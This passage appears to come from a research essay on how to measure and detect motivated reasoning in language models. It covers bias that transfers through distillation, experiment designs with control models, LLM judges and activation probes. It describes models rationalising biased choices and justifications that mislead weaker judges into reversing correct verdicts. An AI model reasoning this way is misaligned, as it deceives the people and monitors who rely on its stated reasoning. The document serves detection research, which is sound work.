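Such models already exist. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) started with a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles over guaranteed payoffs and sometimes rationalised its choices. Training other models to imitate its answers and reasoning made them motivated reasoners too. This worked with models from three families and did not require reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Models could pick up motivated reasoning even when the training examples allowed either choice, so that the original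 model broke no rule in them.

These models choose between a gamble and a guaranteed payoff, and don't investigate data. To test a measure of search effort, researchers would first have to create a teacher that searches in a motivated way, perhaps by rewarding an agent for reaching the same conclusion in many datasets. They would then have to confirm that its students search this way too. If a student had learned only to announce the preferred conclusion without searching for support, a null result would be correct.

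The comparison should include models that are not motivated reasoners, such as the original model, a copy that has learned a new prior from invented documents, and an agent whose software stops it after a fixed number of calls. If a measure flags the motivated model and the copy with the new prior equally often, it detects conflict with expectations but does not show whether a model searched more because it disliked a result or because the result surprised it.

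Researchers also need an independent way to tell which runs contain motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate written reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the model's. When they reduced the ratings to two categories, agreement corrected for chance was 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

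Written reasoning can mislead a weaker judge, however. Howe and Carroll found cases in which a small model correctly judged from the final answer alone that a rule had been broken, but reversed that judgment after reading the justification. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used a second source of evidence, the internal activity of language models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on this activity in models that had received a hint about a multiple-choice question. The probes could identify motivated reasoning even when the written reasoning did not clearly reveal it. Probes require access to a model's internal activity, which open models provide and most commercial ones do not.

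Motivated search may be much easier to detect in a heavily trained model than in one with a slight bias. Howe and Carroll's models became more motivated over ten rounds of training, so researchers could save a copy after each round and test them all. A useful measure should rise as training continues, and the earliest copy whose score differs reliably from the original model's would show how weak a bias the measure can detect.
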